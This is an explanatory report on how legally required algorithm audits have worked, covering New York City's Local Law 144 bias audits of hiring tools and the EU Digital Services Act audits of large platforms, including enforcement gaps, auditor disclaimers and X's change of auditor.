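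An auditor can reduce the risk of audit washing through a contract that requires the company to publish the audit's scope and exclusions wherever it quotes the conclusion, and that allows the auditor to publicly correct misleading descriptions without the company's permission. A company that intends to describe the audit accurately gives up very little by agreeing to these terms.

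## How legally required audits of algorithms have worked

HireVue commissioned its audit voluntarily, but two laws have since made some audits of algorithms compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to choose among applicants for jobs or promotions. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. Both laws require the auditor to be independent but let the audited organisation choose and pay the auditor.

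### What a New York bias audit calculates

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers can't use an automated hiring tool unless they ensure that someone has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants about the tool.

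The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a New York hospital uses a program to choose nurses for interview. The program selects 50 of 100 men (50%) and 135 of 300 women (45%). The impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule that pymetrics used. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. The pymetrics audit left out these combinations.

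Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular result. The hospital could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the program, although a ratio below 0.8 might attract a federal investigation or a lawsuit.

Many programs give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a hospital, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio, which here is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 1. If the hospital interviews only the top 100 applicants and 65 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 35/65, or 0.54. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out that employers set their own cut-offs, so the published figures may not reflect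 how employers use the tools. They studied every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports.

### Whose data the auditor uses

An auditor needs records of who applied and whom the hiring program favoured, and the company that sold the program often holds them. New York City's Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers, so the seller doesn't have to cooperate. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts working with the law. Several said that sellers withheld data or that confidentiality agreements got in the way. One said the rules give so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors also often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no data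 on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is about half male.

An auditor can use an employer's past applications, pool data from several employers that use the same program, or use test data if there aren't enough real applications. According to Cen and Alur (2024) in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, employers can also leave out certain time periods if they disclose it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used real applications and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell what the other 9% used. At least one audit used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group whatever the real program does, so a favourable result is about as likely for a biased program as for a fair one (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

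Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to contain results from the same underlying analyses. The rules allow employers to pool their data, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from a pooled report how the tool has treated JetBlue's applicants.

Missing data can matter even more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 100 people applied to the hospital without stating their sex. If they were all women and the program rejected them all, it would have selected 135 of 400 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.68. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.18. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it puts every applicant with missing data in the same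 group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

### Who decides whether an audit is necessary

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets this test if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the others. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet the test. Two hospitals could buy the same program, and one could avoid the audit by stating that its recruiters give more weight to applicants' CVs than to the program's output.

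For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The team also contacted the employers, and in all found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

The other 253 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

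Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on the published figures could cost much more. Several auditors told Groves's team that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective posting distorts the public record even when auditors are honest. If half of all tools failed the four-fifths rule, and employers posted 40% of the favourable audits but only 10% of the unfavourable ones, 80% of the published audits would be favourable.

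Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because reports in the first collection averaged about 30 ratios each, so an audit can contain one low ratio among many higher ones. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved race, alone or in combination with sex. Readers could therefore learn something from the audits that employers had no obvious wish to advertise.

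### How New York enforced the law

The city's consumer department enforces Local Law 144, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

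The Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, their data, the auditors' independence and whether employers had posted the results properly. If all 17 are real and include the one the department identified, the department caught about 6% of them.

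The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and consult the city's technology office. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it receives so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits.

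In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's review as the development to watch under Local Law 144. It also described Illinois's amended human rights law, which has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since 1 January 2026. Local Law 144, by contrast, only requires employers to measure and publish disparities.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

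Under the DSA, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly audit of whether they comply with the law. Some of their duties are specific, such as giving users a way to report illegal posts. Articles 34 and 35 are broader and require them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health or civic debate.

The auditor gives an opinion on each duty and usually one on the whole service. An opinion can be positive, positive with comments (the service complies but should improve something) or negative. An auditor without enough evidence can issue a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. The table uses figures from *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which also audits platforms under the law.

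| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| Positive overall, with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

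Counts differ slightly between sources. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, probably because it includes the two services without an overall opinion. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, should have published second-round reports but had not done so by December 2025.

One failed duty can be enough to make an audit's overall opinion negative, so the many negative opinions do not necessarily show that the auditors were very strict. The most common failure in 2025 was on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports. They were willing to criticise the companies paying them, at least on duties that are easy to check.

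EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI audited Wikipedia and also did a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick's collection.

### What the platforms' auditors left out

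According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), nine of the 19 services in the first round received several disclaimers, meaning that the auditor gave no opinion. Many of these disclaimers covered duties that the European Commission, which enforces the DSA on the largest services, was already investigating. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no opinion for Facebook and six on which KPMG gave none for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might have important evidence EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach.

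Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that lets auditors skip assessing a platform's compliance with a duty because the Commission is investigating it. All auditors work without some evidence that other people have, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully. If an auditor issues a disclaimer whenever the Commission opens an investigation, readers learn nothing from it about the platform's conduct, since the investigation is already public. The auditors' caution is still understandable, because the Commission might later contradict them and someone might sue.

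Platforms also supplied many of the criteria. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY mostly copied the text of each duty into its report and added Meta's definition of any vague term. PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook had the same weakness.

This probably led EY to overlook at least one problem. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that people who chose this option on Facebook and Instagram didn't stay in it. EY didn't mention the complaint and hadn't defined what would count as a real choice. Criteria also varied between auditors. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms on a duty concerning influencers' advertising. The auditors judged all eight compliant but seem to have understood the duty differently.

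The most serious omission concerned the recommendation systems that decide which posts and videos people see. EY inspected YouTube's code and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description, but it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports on other platforms. A parent wanting to know whether YouTube steers teenagers towards harmful videos would learn very little from this audit. On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had followed a documented process, not whether it had identified the right risks.

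KPMG counted the methods used in the first round of audits and found that auditors had tested outcomes directly for almost 80% of the duties, often as well as testing the platform's procedures. It is harder to tell how thorough these tests were. For one duty, EY reported that it had inspected "a submission" through Facebook's reporting tool and confirmed that Facebook acknowledged it. Holznagel saw no sign of large-scale tests, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal posts and measuring how it responded.

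### How X replaced its auditor

FTI Consulting did give opinions on duties under investigation. In December 2023 the Commission had begun formal proceedings against X, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI judged in 2024 that X had not complied with parts of Articles 34 and 35. Among other things, it criticized X for not considering whether its policy of leaving more borderline posts up but limiting their spread could create risks as well as reduce them. X also told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce the assessment.

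Platforms must publish a reply to each audit, as Google does for EY's recommendations. X used its reply to reject FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, a member of the industry group that recommends disclaimers. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X and AliExpress were the only services from the first round to change auditors.

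X replaced FTI, the only auditor that had given negative opinions on systemic risks, with one it could expect to stay silent about them. Changing auditors isn't improper in itself, and some EU rules require companies to do it periodically. X could also reasonably have disagreed with FTI about a new and vague law. In the second round, no individual duty received a negative opinion, although X's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

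On 5 December 2025, shortly after X published that report, the Commission fined it €120 million for breaching transparency duties, after an investigation that began in 2023. BDO had given no conclusion on those matters, so the fine didn't contradict its audit. FTI's findings on systemic risks supported the Commission's suspicions, but the Commission had not yet reached a decision on them.

The same problem makes it hard to check the other auditors' opinions against the Commission's decisions. By December 2025 the Commission had opened 15 investigations and concluded three, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with the fine. Auditors had often declined to give an opinion on the duties under investigation, so those cases can't be used to check their work.

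### Auditing a whole system

Even a good audit under either law can miss problems that arise when several tools are used together. Suppose a hospital uses one program to rank CVs, another to score video interviews and a third to mark a test. At each stage, the remaining women have an impact ratio of 0.9, so each program satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which is below the required 0.8. Because Local Law 144 requires audits of individual tools, the hospital could publish three favourable reports even though the process as a whole fails the rule.

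Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents about auditing systems in this wider sense, seven of them about hiring. Of the 58, 38 are only proposals or sketches, so they would give a lawmaker little to copy. Only 26 use the word "auditor", usually without specifying the auditor's position or qualifications. In 27, developers of the audited system took part in the audit, and many documents divide the work among several people without making clear who is responsible for the conclusion. The search was done in November 2024, so newer methods may be more developed.

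### What a more independent auditor would change

Groves and colleagues heard of employers that had another department of their own company do the "independent" audit. New York's consumer department could prevent this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did. Auditors would also have less reason to choose flattering data. Under the same system in Europe, X could not have replaced FTI as its auditor.

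But the employer would still decide whether it needed an audit at all. The auditor would still use the median score and leave out people whose race or sex was missing, because the city's rules set those criteria. And the hotline would still misdirect complaints. The city could fix the first problem by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses. Employers would also find it much harder to hide an unfavourable audit if they had to send all audits to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

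The main weakness in FTI's audit of X was that X could reject the recommendations and hire another auditor before the Commission had made a decision. A ban on consulting or a longer gap between jobs wouldn't have changed that. Whether FTI would report problems was a lesser concern, because it reported serious failings even though X had chosen and paid it.

The disclaimers stem partly from a lack of independence, since accounting firms may not want to upset large clients. But an assigned auditor would also worry about contradicting the Commission. The Commission could state that auditors must give an opinion based on the evidence they have, and protect them from liability if they work carefully. It could also define vague terms such as "promptly", so that auditors have less reason to borrow the platforms' definitions. Holznagel would prefer auditors to interpret the law themselves, because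 any disagreements between them could help settle what it means.

### The case for giving these laws time

One auditor compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. New York's auditors had a few months between the final rules and the start of enforcement, whereas financial auditors have had more than a century to develop their methods. The first platform auditors had to judge compliance with duties that nobody had audited before.

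Both laws have also produced records that didn't exist before. The first European reports came to almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*. Outsiders learned from EY's report that Facebook interprets its duty to handle certain complaints in a "timely" way as handling them within 72 hours. Facebook treats violations as "frequent" only once someone has broken the rules seven times in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours in the region concerned. EY didn't question these definitions, but a regulator can now challenge them if it considers them too lenient. In New York, the published audits allowed Gerchick and colleagues to find the random test data and missing applicants. Some of the companies audited there also wrote their first proper description of an AI system they were already using.

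The share of negative opinions on platforms' duties fell from 11% to 6%, but this is weak evidence that the platforms are improving, because four services were new to the second round and X had replaced its most critical auditor. Wikipedia also went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, with the same auditor. This may be partly because KPMG counted each of that auditor's opinions on a whole article of the law as an opinion on every duty in the article.

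Auditors should improve their tests and documentation with practice, but practice won't stop an employer from deciding that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Groves works, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. Some employers and auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and the city keeps no public archive, so the researchers' saved copies of some audits may be the only ones the public can still read.
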